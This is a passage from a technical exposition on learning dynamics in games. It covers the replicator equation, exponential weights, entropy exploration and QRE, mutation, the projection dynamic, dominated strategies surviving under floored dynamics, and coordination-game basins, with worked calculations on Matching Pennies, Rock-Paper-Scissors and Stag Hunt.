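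Play also cycles in some games that are not zero-sum. *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) extended recurrence to harmonic games, in which the gains and losses from all single-player deviations add up to zero at every combination of pure strategies. Matching Pennies is both zero-sum and harmonic.

### Why the average settles anyway

The row player's log-odds, $\log\frac{x}{1-x}$, change at the rate $4(y - \tfrac12)$. As in the three-row game, they return to their starting value after a full cycle, so $y$ averages exactly one half over the cycle, and so does $x$. Partway through a cycle, the average of $y$ differs from one half by the change in the log-odds divided by $4t$, and this error shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

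A more general argument needs no closed loops. Under the replicator equation, $\log x_a$ grows at the rate $v_a - \bar v$, the payoff of strategy $a$ minus the player's average payoff. Adding this up from time 0 to time $t$ gives

$$\int_0^t (v_a - \bar v)\,ds = \log x_a(t) - \log x_a(0) \le \log\frac{1}{x_a(0)}.$$

The left side is how much better the player would have done by playing strategy $a$ throughout. If the player starts from the uniform mixture over $n$ strategies, this total never exceeds $\log n$, whatever the opponents do. Its average over time is therefore at most $(\log n)/t$, which tends to zero, so the replicator equation is a no-regret rule.

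If every player follows a no-regret rule, the long-run frequencies of their joint play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Such an equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of strategies from which no player could gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed strategy while the others follow the distribution. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, it allows the players' choices to be correlated.

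In a two-player zero-sum game, the correlation does no harm. One player's gains are the other's losses, so the payoffs from play cancel when we add the two average regrets, and the sum is exactly the NashConv of the two averaged strategies. With three strategies each and a uniform start, this NashConv is at most $2\log 3/50 \approx 0.044$ after 50 units of time.

This can fail in other games, such as Hawk–Dove. Suppose a lottery selects Hawk for the row player and Dove for the column player with probability 0.8, and the reverse with probability 0.2. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so the lottery is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But if the players randomize independently with the same frequencies, the row player plays Hawk with probability 0.8 and the column player with probability 0.2. Sometimes both then play Hawk, and sometimes both play Dove. Each player has a regret of 0.12, so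 the profile is not a Nash equilibrium.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a more extreme case from Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, in which a coarse correlated equilibrium puts all its weight on strategies that are strictly worse than some alternative whatever the opponents do. The replicator equation eliminates such strategies, so a no-regret guarantee alone can rule out less behavior than the equation does.

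Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show that in two-player games, including those that are not zero-sum, time averages under the replicator equation approach the set of Nash equilibria if all probabilities stay above some positive level. Their proof uses the fact that, with two players, a strategy's payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so its average payoff equals its payoff against the opponent's average strategy. This equality does not hold in general with three players.

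### Finite steps spiral outward

Let $X = x - \tfrac12$ and $Y = y - \tfrac12$. Close to the centre, the replicator equations become $\dot X = Y$ and $\dot Y = -X$, which describe motion in a circle. A step of size $\delta$ ends slightly outside the circle, at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ times the original distance from the centre. After $N$ steps the distance has grown by a factor of about $e^{N\delta^2/2}$.

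Over the 50,000 steps of size 0.001 that Muller and colleagues used, a small orbit makes eight turns and grows by about 2.5 percent. For the same number of steps at Lanctot and colleagues' step size of 0.01, the formula gives growth by a factor of 12. Exponential weights drift outward at the same rate near the centre.

The drift never stops on its own. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that exponential weights move away from interior equilibria in KL divergence. Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently showed that any constant step size eventually takes play to the boundary of the strategy space unless it starts at an equilibrium. If the step size is small enough and the game has a single equilibrium that uses every strategy, the probabilities of at least two strategies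 then repeatedly fall close to zero and recover. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that a randomised version of the rule, which uses sampling, also converges to the boundary.

A constant step size also weakens the guarantee for the average strategies. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the standard bound that Cheung quotes for a player's average regret is twice the step size plus a term that shrinks over time. At a step size of 0.001, the part that doesn't shrink is 0.002, so the average strategies remain a good approximation of the equilibrium long after the current strategies have stopped approximating it.

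### What a floor of 0.05 does

The calculation in this subsection is original and does not come from a published source.

If every strategy has a minimum probability of 0.05 ($\gamma = 0.1$) and both players follow continuous-time PRD, both Heads probabilities stay between 0.05 and 0.95. A loop is widest in the $x$ direction where $y = 0.5$, so the largest loop that fits passes through (0.95, 0.5), where the conserved product is $0.95 \times 0.05 \times 0.25 \approx 0.0119$. Loops inside it never reach the minimum, so play on them cycles forever, as it does without a minimum.

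Play that starts further out, at (0.9, 0.9), where the product is 0.0081, reaches the floor. The row player's probability of Heads, $x$, rises to 0.95 while $y$ is still above one half, and the floor under Tails stops it there. $y$ continues to fall, and once it drops below one half, Tails earns the row player more than Heads, so $x$ starts to fall. Play therefore leaves the limit at (0.95, 0.5) and follows the loop through that point. This loop just touches the other three limits, at (0.5, 0.05), (0.05, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.95), so the floor has no further effect.

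Every trajectory that starts outside this loop joins it in the same way, in less than one turn, so the floor limits the cycle's size but does not end it. NashConv varies between 0.90 and 1.50 along the loop, and the time average of the strategies over each turn is exactly the equilibrium. Lowering the floor to 0.01 only widens the final cycle, to the loop through (0.99, 0.5).

With finite steps, the inner loops also widen slowly, so play from any start except the exact equilibrium ends up near the same cycle. Starting 0.01 from the centre, play with steps of size 0.001 needs about nine million updates to reach the floor. The floor's main benefit here is that it stops the drift from continuing to the edge, where almost-extinct strategies would take longer and longer to recover.

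Mixing in uniform play after each update, as Lanctot and colleagues did for their other two solvers, does not end the cycle either. The replicator equation updates each player's internal strategy, and the difference $y - \tfrac12$ in the opponent's actual play is $1 - \gamma$ times the difference in its internal strategy. The internal strategies therefore follow the original loops at $1 - \gamma$ times the speed, and actual play follows smaller copies of those loops. The pull towards uniform play damps the cycle only if it is part of the update itself.

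### Entropy exploration turns the circle into a spiral

Entropy exploration does this. In the version known as Q-learning dynamics, a learner keeps an estimate $Q_i$ of each strategy's payoff, moves it a little towards the latest payoff at every step, and plays strategy $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q_i/T}$. The temperature $T$ controls how much the learner explores. At a high temperature, play is nearly uniform, and at a low one the learner almost always picks the strategy with the highest estimate. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, write the continuous-time version as

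$$\dot x_i = x_i\Big[(u_i - \bar u) - T\Big(\log x_i - \sum_j x_j \log x_j\Big)\Big].$$

The first bracket is the replicator equation. The second bracket slows the growth of common strategies and speeds up the growth of rare ones. As a probability approaches zero, its logarithm tends to minus infinity, so the push away from zero grows without limit and no strategy disappears.

Near the centre of Matching Pennies, the equations become

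$$\dot X = Y - TX, \qquad \dot Y = -X - TY,$$

with eigenvalues $-T \pm i$. The imaginary part still makes play circle, but the negative real part shrinks every deviation. At $T = 0.1$, the distance from the equilibrium falls by 47 percent with each turn. A floor is inactive near an interior equilibrium and so has nothing to shrink deviations with, however high it is set, as long as the equilibrium lies above it.

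The pull also has to overcome the outward drift from finite steps. One step multiplies the distance from the centre by $\sqrt{(1-\delta T)^2 + \delta^2}$, which is below 1 whenever

$$\delta < \frac{2T}{1+T^2}.$$

With a step size of 0.001, any temperature between 0.0005 and 2,000 gives local convergence. Even very weak exploration works if the steps are small enough.

Leonardos and colleagues proved convergence for a much larger class, weighted zero-sum network games. Each player in such a game plays a two-player game with every neighbour, using the same mixed strategy in all of them, and the players' total payoffs, multiplied by fixed positive weights, always sum to zero. If every player has a positive temperature, the game has exactly one quantal response equilibrium (QRE), and play converges to it exponentially fast from any start with all probabilities positive. A QRE is a profile $p$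 in which

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

for every strategy of every player, with each $u_i$ computed against the others' strategies in $p$.

The proof follows the weighted KL divergence from the QRE to current play. Without exploration, the payoff terms in its rate of change cancel, as they did for the conserved quantity above. With exploration they still cancel, and what remains is

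$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_k w_k D(p_k \,\|\, x_k) = -\sum_k w_k T_k\big[D(p_k \,\|\, x_k) + D(x_k \,\|\, p_k)\big],$$

where $D$ is KL divergence and player $k$ has weight $w_k$, temperature $T_k$, QRE strategy $p_k$ and current strategy $x_k$. The right side is negative everywhere except at the QRE. This holds for any number of players and any positive temperatures. Outside zero-sum games, low temperatures may not be enough.

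### The price of convergence

In ordinary Matching Pennies the QRE is the Nash equilibrium at every temperature, because the equilibrium happens to be uniform. In most games the pull moves the rest point. Leonardos and colleagues use an asymmetric version in which the row player's payoffs are 2 and −2 from Heads and 0 and 2 from Tails, against the column player's Heads and Tails respectively. The column player's payoffs are minus twice these amounts. The only Nash equilibrium has $x = 1/3$ and $y = 2/3$. Solving the QRE conditions with equal temperatures gives:

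| Temperature | $x$ and $y$ at the rest point | NashConv | Time for a small deviation to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.667 | 0 | never |
| 0.1 | 0.328, 0.655 | 0.05 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.316, 0.602 | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.320, 0.541 | 0.32 | 0.7 |

A floor of 0.05 would leave the rest point at the Nash equilibrium, but play would not approach it. Entropy exploration makes play converge, but to a different point, and faster convergence means a larger error.

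*Beyond Strict Competition* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) shows that in any game, no player's regret at a QRE exceeds the highest temperature times the logarithm of the largest number of strategies. At $T = 0.5$ this bound is 0.35 per player, while the actual regrets in the asymmetric game are 0.12 and 0.08. The paper also covers games that are close to zero-sum. If the gains from deviating in an $N$-player game differ by less than $d$ from those in some zero-sum network game, the KL divergence from that network game's QRE to current play eventually falls to at most $Nd$ divided by the lowest temperature. Higher temperatures tighten this bound but loosen the one on regret, so the QRE may be a worse approximation to a Nash equilibrium.

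One remedy is to lower the temperature slowly, so that play keeps up with the moving QRE and ends near a Nash equilibrium. Leonardos and colleagues tried two such schedules in the asymmetric game, and both led to the Nash equilibrium. With a constant step size, the temperature cannot go all the way to zero, because at some point the outward drift would outweigh the pull toward the QRE.

The paper's network experiments show that exploration can also make learning end at the same point in every run. Seven players stand in a line between two dummy players whose choices are fixed. Each of the seven wants to match the next player and differ from the previous one. The game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, in which the odd-numbered players choose Tails and the even-numbered players are indifferent. Without exploration, the even-numbered players ended at different mixtures in each of 100 runs.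 When all seven explored, every run ended at the same QRE. When only the first three explored, the final mixtures of players 4 and 6 still varied from run to run.

Leonardos and colleagues found that play in the asymmetric game converged even when only the column player explored. The row player, who does not explore, stops adjusting at a mixed strategy only when Heads and Tails earn the same, which requires $y = 2/3$ exactly. The column player therefore ends at its exact Nash strategy despite exploring, and its exploration moves the row player away from Nash instead. At a column temperature of 0.5, for example, $x$ is 0.304. Above a column temperature of about 5.8, the row player is no longer indifferent and this result no longer holds.

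### Mutation, and ways to remove the error

A mutation term also pulls play inwards, but in proportion to probabilities where entropy exploration uses their logarithms:

$$\dot x_i = x_i(u_i - \bar u) + \mu(r_i - x_i).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mutation rate and $r$ is a reference strategy, often the uniform mixture. In Matching Pennies with a uniform reference, the eigenvalues at the centre are $-\mu \pm i$, the same as for entropy exploration with $T = \mu$. *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki, 2022) proves that play in every two-player zero-sum game converges exponentially fast to a single rest point, where NashConv is at most $2\mu$.

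The rest point is a Nash equilibrium only if the reference strategies already form one. This suggests removing the error by periodically replacing the reference with the current strategy. Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that a discrete version of this procedure reaches an exact Nash equilibrium, even when the players observe noisy payoffs. They also found that, for a fixed reference, the step size must shrink roughly in proportion to $\mu$ when $\mu$ is small, as the calculation for Matching Pennies suggests.

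Mutation is more robust to noise than the best-known alternative, optimistic learning, in which each player assumes that the next payoffs will resemble the latest ones. Optimistic exponential weights converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games when players see exact payoffs, but they may cycle or diverge when the payoffs are noisy.

In *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization*, Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025) remove the error without changing any reference. They add a quadratic penalty to only one player's payoffs and let both players learn by gradient steps. As with one-sided exploration above, the penalised player ends at its exact equilibrium strategy if the penalty is below a threshold that depends on the game. A second run with the roles reversed gives the other player's strategy.

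The most a player can lose to a best-responding opponent rises linearly as its strategy moves away from the equilibrium, so the minimum is a sharp corner. A small smooth penalty is not steep enough to move the minimum. In the test game, a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors with unequal payoffs, the strategy stays exactly at the equilibrium for penalty strengths below 2.5. Penalising both players instead leaves an error at every positive strength. The distance to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, and a variant of the method does not require knowing the threshold.

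Players can also play their averaged strategies directly. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) converts a rule whose time averages converge into a new rule whose current strategies are those averages. This loses no information in two-player games. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, so a player can use the payoffs against successive averages to work out what each strategy would have earned against the opponent's latest unaveraged one. When the conversion is applied to optimistic exponential weights in zero-sum games with $d$ strategies, the error after $t$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $(\log d)/t$.

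That rate requires players to see what every strategy would have earned. If they see only their own payoffs, the bound falls much more slowly, as $(d/t)^{1/5}$ up to logarithmic factors. If they also see the opponent's choices, convergence can be much faster. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) gives a method for this case whose current strategies approach equilibrium at a rate that is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, in both the number of strategies and the number of rounds.

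## Rock-Paper-Scissors with an inferior duplicate: dominated strategies that survive

In Matching Pennies, play drifts outward only because the steps have a finite size. In some versions of Rock-Paper-Scissors, the replicator equation pushes play outward even in continuous time. Lahkar and Sandholm (2008), in *The Projection Dynamic and the Geometry of Population Games*, call the game "bad" when a loss costs more than a win earns. In their example a win earns 2 and a loss costs 3:

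| Payoff to the row strategy | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| **Paper** | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| **Scissors** | −3 | 2 | 0 |

Members of a single population meet at random and play this game. Two players who start with the same mixed strategy behave identically. The only Nash equilibrium gives Rock, Paper and Scissors a share of one third each.

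### Ever longer stays at the corners

Adding up the proportional growth rates of the three shares gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log(x_R x_P x_S) = -\frac32 \sum_i \Big(x_i - \frac13\Big)^2.$$

The right side is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, so the product keeps falling and play approaches the edges of the simplex. Near the equilibrium, a small deviation roughly doubles with each turn, which takes 4.4 units of time. When the payoffs differ from pair to pair, play spirals inward if the determinant of the payoff table is positive and outward if it is negative, according to the survey *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008). With zeros for ties, the determinant is the product of the three wins minus the product of the three losses, here 8 − 27 = −19.

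Near pure Rock, Paper earns about 2 more than the average and Scissors about 3 less. If Paper, growing at rate 2, takes time $\tau$ to become common, Scissors shrinks by a factor of $e^{3\tau}$ in that time. Once Paper dominates, Scissors takes $1.5\tau$ to grow back at rate 2. Each stay near a pure strategy therefore lasts about 1.5 times as long as the one before, and each full cycle through the three strategies about 3.4 times as long as the last. Regret is also high during these long stays, since a player who switched to the winning reply would gain about 2.

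The time average never settles either, because the latest stay always makes up a large part of the elapsed time. At the end of a stay at Rock, the last stays at Rock, Scissors and Paper have lengths in the ratio 9:6:4. Earlier rounds have the same ratio, so the average is 9/19 Rock, 6/19 Scissors and 4/19 Paper. The average then moves towards Paper, and in the long run it circles a triangle with three such corners. Viossat's *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria* (2012) credits this result to Zeeman and to Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer's *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation* (1995). The same triangle attracts the best-reply dynamics, in which the population moves steadily towards its current best response.

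If two players used the averaged strategy independently, each could gain about 0.32 by deviating. This is consistent with the no-regret property of the replicator equation. Under that equation, the players nearly always make the same choice and tie, and no fixed strategy would have earned more. As in the Hawk–Dove lottery, averaging each player's strategy separately removes the correlation.

Cycles of this kind also occur in other games. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a three-strategy game in which fictitious play ends up in a cycle of six strategy combinations. The replicator equation does the same in this game. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) uses a graph with an arrow for each profitable switch by one player, like the graph used in α-Rank. It proves that every cycle with no arrow leading out of it is stable under both the replicator equation and the best-reply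 dynamics.

### A floor fixes the length of a turn

The calculations for PRD from here on are original, not published results. In continuous-time PRD with a floor of 0.01, the product of the three shares falls while all are above the floor, so some share eventually reaches the floor unless play starts at the equilibrium.

Suppose Scissors is at the floor while Paper replaces Rock. Scissors stays there until its payoff exceeds the average, which happens at 0.447 Rock, 0.543 Paper and 0.01 Scissors. Play leaves the floor at this point whatever its earlier history and follows the same path afterwards, so all trajectories merge into a single cycle.

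No share ever has to recover from below 0.01, so the stays stop lengthening, and a turn takes about 8 units of time. For a small floor $\varepsilon$, a turn takes roughly $1.5\log(1/\varepsilon) + 1.2$ units, so a floor ten times lower adds about 3.5 units. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) describes a biological parallel in finite populations. In two random versions of a well-known model of cyclic competition, at least one species dies out in finite time. But if extinct species can return, for example by immigration, the cycling continues with a finite average time per turn.

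The floor also restores the time average to the Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy has probability one third. Relabelling Rock as Paper, Paper as Scissors and Scissors as Rock leaves the game unchanged, so it must also leave the only cycle unchanged. Each strategy therefore averages exactly one third over each cycle. This result depends on the symmetry of the game, and the current strategies still never converge.

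### Twin, and the proof that it dies out

The game adds a fourth strategy, Twin, to Rock-Paper-Scissors. Twin copies Scissors but always earns 0.1 less, and opponents earn the same against it as against Scissors. Scissors strictly dominates Twin, which means that Scissors earns more whatever opponents play.

Under the replicator equation, the average payoff cancels when one compares the two growth rates:

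$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x_T}{x_S} = (u_T - \bar u) - (u_S - \bar u) = -0.1.$$

The ratio of Twin to Scissors falls by a factor of ten every 23 units of time. Scissors' share can never exceed one, so Twin's share must tend to zero. The proof doesn't require play to converge, so it also applies when the population swings from corner to corner. Ethan Akin published the general result in 1980. According to the survey *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (2011), many later results for other rules have very similar proofs. Exponential weights have exactly the same property, because each step of size $\delta$ multiplies the ratio by $e^{-0.1\delta}$.

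The replicator equation can also eliminate strategies that a player ought to keep. Viossat constructed a seven-strategy game with a single Nash equilibrium. From almost every starting point, all the strategies used in that equilibrium die out, and play ends up cycling among three others.

### The projection dynamic

The projection dynamic gives a different answer for Twin. When every strategy is in use, it is

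$$\dot x_i = u_i - \frac1n \sum_k u_k.$$

Payoffs here determine the absolute change in a strategy's share, whereas in the replicator equation they determine the proportional change. The average payoff is also unweighted, so a rare strategy counts as much as a common one. At the edge of the simplex, an unused strategy that earns no more than the average of the strategies in use stays unused and does not count toward the average. Geometrically, the population moves in the feasible direction closest to the payoff vector.

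PRD, by contrast, projects the result of a replicator step, and its boundary is the floor instead of zero.

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016), in *Riemannian Game Dynamics*, place the replicator equation and the projection dynamic in one family. The population chooses its rates of change $z_i$, which must sum to zero, to maximise a gain minus a cost of motion:

$$\sum_i u_i z_i - \frac12\sum_i \frac{z_i^2}{x_i} \quad\text{(replicator)}, \qquad \sum_i u_i z_i - \frac12\sum_i z_i^2 \quad\text{(projection)}.$$

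Setting the derivative of the first expression to zero gives $z_i = x_i(u_i - \mu)$, and the sum condition makes $\mu$ the average payoff weighted by the shares $x_i$. The second expression gives $z_i = u_i - \mu$, where $\mu$ is the unweighted average payoff. The first expression heavily penalizes changes to a rare strategy's share, so the share never reaches zero. Under the second, the share can reach zero in finite time and later become positive again.

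Sandholm and colleagues used this to make Twin survive. In the interior, the difference $x_T - x_S$ falls at rate 0.1, so Twin loses ground to Scissors there too. But when Twin reaches zero first, it stays there while Scissors keeps falling. Once Scissors also reaches zero, only Rock and Paper remain, and the difference is back to zero. When Paper becomes common enough, Scissors returns and Twin follows almost immediately.

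They prove that the game has a stable closed orbit that all nearby play joins in finite time, and that Twin's share varies along it between 0 and about 0.359. The proof splits the orbit into eight pieces, on each of which the rule is linear and can be solved exactly. They could compute the points where the pieces meet only numerically, so the computed orbit might have failed to close by a tiny amount, which they bound at about $10^{-13}$. But all play that reaches a whole stretch of the Rock–Paper edge later passes through the same point, so this error makes no difference and the true orbit closes exactly.

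### The same failure under PRD

PRD breaks the elimination proof in much the same way. While Rock and Paper hold most of the probability, Scissors and Twin both fall to the floor, which resets the ratio between them to one, however low it was before. When Paper becomes common enough, both leave the floor at almost the same time and grow from the same starting probability.

With a floor of 0.01, about 3.5 units of time pass between this moment and Twin's peak. In that time, a handicap of 0.1 lowers the ratio only to about 0.7. In numerical integration, Twin's share peaks once per turn at about 0.38, when Scissors has about 0.54. Every strategy survives trivially under PRD because its share can't fall below 0.01, but Twin rises far above that minimum.

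Lowering the floor helps little. Dividing it by 100 lengthens the climb by about 2.3 units of time, which lowers the ratio at the peak by about a fifth.

The projection can upset the ratio above the floor as well. When another strategy is at its floor, the projection subtracts the same amount $\lambda$ from the rates of change of Scissors and Twin, and

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x_T}{x_S} = -0.1 + \lambda\Big(\frac{1}{x_S} - \frac{1}{x_T}\Big).$$

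If Twin is much more common than Scissors, the last term is positive and can outweigh the handicap, letting the dominated strategy gain on the better one.

Adding Twin also creates a rest point at the corner where Rock has 0.97 and the other three strategies have 0.01 each, and this point attracts play that starts close to it. Paper earns 1.9 more than the average there, so players would gain by switching to it, and without Twin it slowly takes over. With Twin, the projection must keep two losing strategies at the floor, and it takes half of the required amount from Paper. This is more than Paper's own growth, so Paper stays at its minimum. The cycle described above avoids this rest point because Paper has already risen well above the floor by the time Scissors and Twin reach it.

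### How common is survival?

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics*, argue that elimination is the exception. They prove that a strictly dominated strategy survives in some game under any rule that meets four conditions:

- The motion changes continuously with payoffs and shares.
- Growth rates correlate positively with payoffs whenever the population moves.
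- The population rests only at Nash equilibria.
- An unused best response enters the population when play is not at equilibrium.

The replicator equation fails the last two conditions, but a small change makes it satisfy them. In one example, Hofbauer and Sandholm combined nine parts of the replicator equation with one part of the Smith dynamic, in which people consider a strategy picked at random and are more likely to switch the more they would gain. Under this mixture, Twin survived in a bad Rock-Paper-Scissors game despite a slight handicap. Their theorem doesn't cover PRD, because PRD's velocity changes abruptly at the floor and it can come to rest away from equilibrium, so the calculation above is needed to show that Twin survives under PRD.

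Twin can survive even with a sizable handicap. In a version of the game with a win of 1 and a loss of 2, Hofbauer and Sandholm found that under the pure Smith dynamic Twin repeatedly reached at least 10 percent of the population for handicaps up to 0.31, and at least 1 percent for handicaps up to 0.66. Under rules covered by the theorem, a dominated strategy can survive only if play never settles, because any resting point is a Nash equilibrium, which excludes dominated strategies.

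In *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) attribute the survival of dominated strategies to an advantage for rare strategies. Under the replicator equation, the strategy with the higher payoff always has the higher proportional growth rate, regardless of how common it is. Many other rules give rare strategies an advantage that can offset a slightly lower payoff. They show that an advantage for common strategies can have the same effect. PRD has both biases, because the floor supports the rarest strategies and the equal subtraction favours the more common ones among those above the floor.

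Other forms of exploration treat Twin differently. Under entropy exploration with temperature $T$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x_T}{x_S} = -0.1 - T\log\frac{x_T}{x_S},$$

so the ratio settles at $e^{-0.1/T}$ whether or not play cycles. This is 0.37 at a temperature of 0.1 but only 0.00005 at 0.01. Reducing the temperature therefore removes Twin almost completely, which reducing the floor does not. In bad Rock-Paper-Scissors without Twin, any temperature above 1/6 also makes the equilibrium attract nearby play.

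Uniform mixing, which Lanctot and colleagues used with Hedge, avoids this problem. Hedge's running scores still track how much worse Twin does, even when Twin's probability is minimal. The internal ratio therefore keeps falling, while Twin's share in actual play tends to the minimum $\gamma/n$. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm draw the same contrast for the projection dynamic. They show that a learner that keeps cumulative scores eliminates dominated strategies even if its probabilities can reach zero, because it retains the scores when they do. PRD stores only the current probabilities, so when two strategies are both at the floor, it has no record of which one did better.

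### Rest points and convergence compared

The projection dynamic has the defect of keeping dominated strategies in play, but it has advantages elsewhere. The next table compares it with the replicator equation. In a potential game, the slopes of a single function give all the payoff differences. In a stable game, broadly, strategies lose relative payoff as they become more common; formally, $(y-x)^\top(F(y)-F(x)) \le 0$ for any two mixtures $x$ and $y$, where $F$ lists the payoffs. Symmetric zero-sum games are the borderline case, where equality always holds.

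| | Replicator equation | Projection dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Rest points | All strategies in use earn the same | Exactly the Nash equilibria |
| Motion at the edge | Continuous; no strategy enters or leaves | Jumps; strategies can leave and return |
| Potential games | Climbs the potential; can stop at rest points that are not Nash equilibria | Climbs the potential; approaches Nash equilibria |
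| Strictly stable games | Converges to the equilibrium if every strategy starts in use | Converges from every start |
| Symmetric zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium | KL divergence from equilibrium stays constant | Straight-line distance stays constant away from the edges |
| Strictly dominated strategies | Die out if every strategy starts in use | Can survive |

PRD behaves like the projection dynamic at the boundary but lacks its guarantee about rest points. In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, play that starts far from the equilibrium merges into the largest circle that fits inside the simplex under the projection dynamic. Under PRD, it merges into the largest replicator loop that never drops below the floor, as in Matching Pennies.

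In potential games, PRD can even lower the potential. A game with one player is a potential game whose potential is that player's payoff. Suppose the earlier player, whose strategies always earn 0, 0.1 and −10, has a floor of 0.1 and current probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Keeping the third strategy at the floor takes more probability from the second strategy than the second gains through its own growth, so PRD moves probability from the second strategy to the first and the player's payoff falls.

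## Coordination games: which equilibrium is reached and how exploration changes it

In Matching Pennies and Rock-Paper-Scissors, play without exploration keeps circling. In a coordination game both players want to match, so play settles, but it can settle in more than one place. The example here has two strategies, A and B:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
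| **Row plays B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' probabilities of A. Against $y$, the row player earns $2y$ from A and $1-y$ from B, so the replicator equations are

$$\dot x = x(1-x)(3y-1), \qquad \dot y = y(1-y)(3x-1).$$

The game has three Nash equilibria: both players choose A, both choose B, or both choose A with probability one third. The first two are strict and attract nearby play, while the mixed equilibrium repels almost all play near it.

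### The starting point decides

If both players start with the same probability $x$ of playing A, their probabilities stay equal and the equations reduce to $\dot x = x(1-x)(3x-1)$. This probability rises to one if it starts above one third and falls to zero if it starts below, in which case both players end up earning 1 instead of the 2 they could have earned.

For unequal starts, dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that

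$$\frac{x(1-x)^2}{y(1-y)^2}$$

never changes. In Matching Pennies the players' KL divergences from the mixed equilibrium have a constant sum; here their difference is constant. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, use constants of this kind to find basins of attraction. The basin of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which play reaches it. In the present game the two basins meet along the curve

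$$x^2 + xy + y^2 - 2(x+y) + 1 = 0,$$

which runs from (0, 1) through the mixed equilibrium to (1, 0). It bends, so the players' average probability of A does not settle the matter. From (0.1, 0.6) the average is 0.35, above one third, yet play goes to B. From (0.1, 0.7) it goes to A.

The basin of A covers 73.6 percent of all starting points and the basin of B covers the other 26.4 percent, so a starting point drawn uniformly at random leads to an average payoff of about 1.74. Panageas and Piliouras found the same shares in a Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone.

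### Why play climbs, and what it climbs

Coordination games with two strategies per player are potential games. An exact potential game has a single function $\phi$ of the strategy combination such that, whenever one player switches strategy, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as $\phi$ does. In a weighted potential game, the two changes are proportional, with a fixed positive factor for each player.

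Both players always earn the same in the example, so their common payoff serves as the potential. With mixed strategies it is $\Phi = 2xy + (1-x)(1-y)$, and under the replicator equations

$$\dot\Phi = x(1-x)(3y-1)^2 + y(1-y)(3x-1)^2.$$

Under replicator dynamics, the rate of change of the players' shared payoff is the sum of two variances, one for each player's payoffs across its own strategies. Variances cannot be negative, and both are zero only at a rest point, so the shared payoff rises everywhere else. Play therefore cannot cycle, because returning to an earlier position would require the payoff to fall. The same argument works in any potential game, with the potential in place of the shared payoff.

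A rising potential shows that play approaches a set of rest points, but not that it settles at one of them, because some games have a continuum of rest points. Panageas and Piliouras proved that every path converges to a single rest point in two classes of potential game: networks of coordination games and congestion games with linear costs. They also proved that almost no starting points lead to an unstable rest point.

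Replicator play increases the potential until it reaches a local maximum, which need not be the highest one. From $x = y = 0.2$, the potential rises from 0.72 to 1 at the B equilibrium, although it is 2 at A. A higher potential can also mean lower payoffs for the players. In the Stag Hunt from *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020), two stag hunters earn 3 each and two hare hunters earn 1.5 each. A player who hunts stag alone earns 0, while the partner who hunts hare earns 2. A player loses 1 by switching away from a joint stag hunt and 1.5 by switching away from a joint hare hunt, so the potential is highest when both hunt hare. If both players start by choosing each action with probability one half, they earn 1.625 each on average. Replicator play then increases the potential until both hunt hare and earn 1.5 each.

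### A test for where play will end

Local stability means that play converges to a strict equilibrium if it starts close enough, but it doesn't specify how close. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) gives a test for convergence that uses the payoff table and the starting point. The test applies to two-player games with finitely many strategies, where the target is a strict pure equilibrium and every strategy starts with positive probability. It doesn't require a potential game or knowledge of the game's other equilibria.

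The test follows the logarithm of the target strategy's probability divided by that of each alternative. Let $X$ be the smallest of these log ratios for the row player and $Y$ the smallest for the column player. The payoffs give functions $F$ and $G$ such that $X$ grows at least as fast as $F(Y)$, and $Y$ at least as fast as $G(X)$. Replacing "at least as fast" with "exactly as fast" gives a simpler system with a conserved quantity, and from this Hirota builds

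$$E = \int_{X_0}^{X} |G(s)|\,ds + \int_{Y_0}^{Y} |F(s)|\,ds.$$

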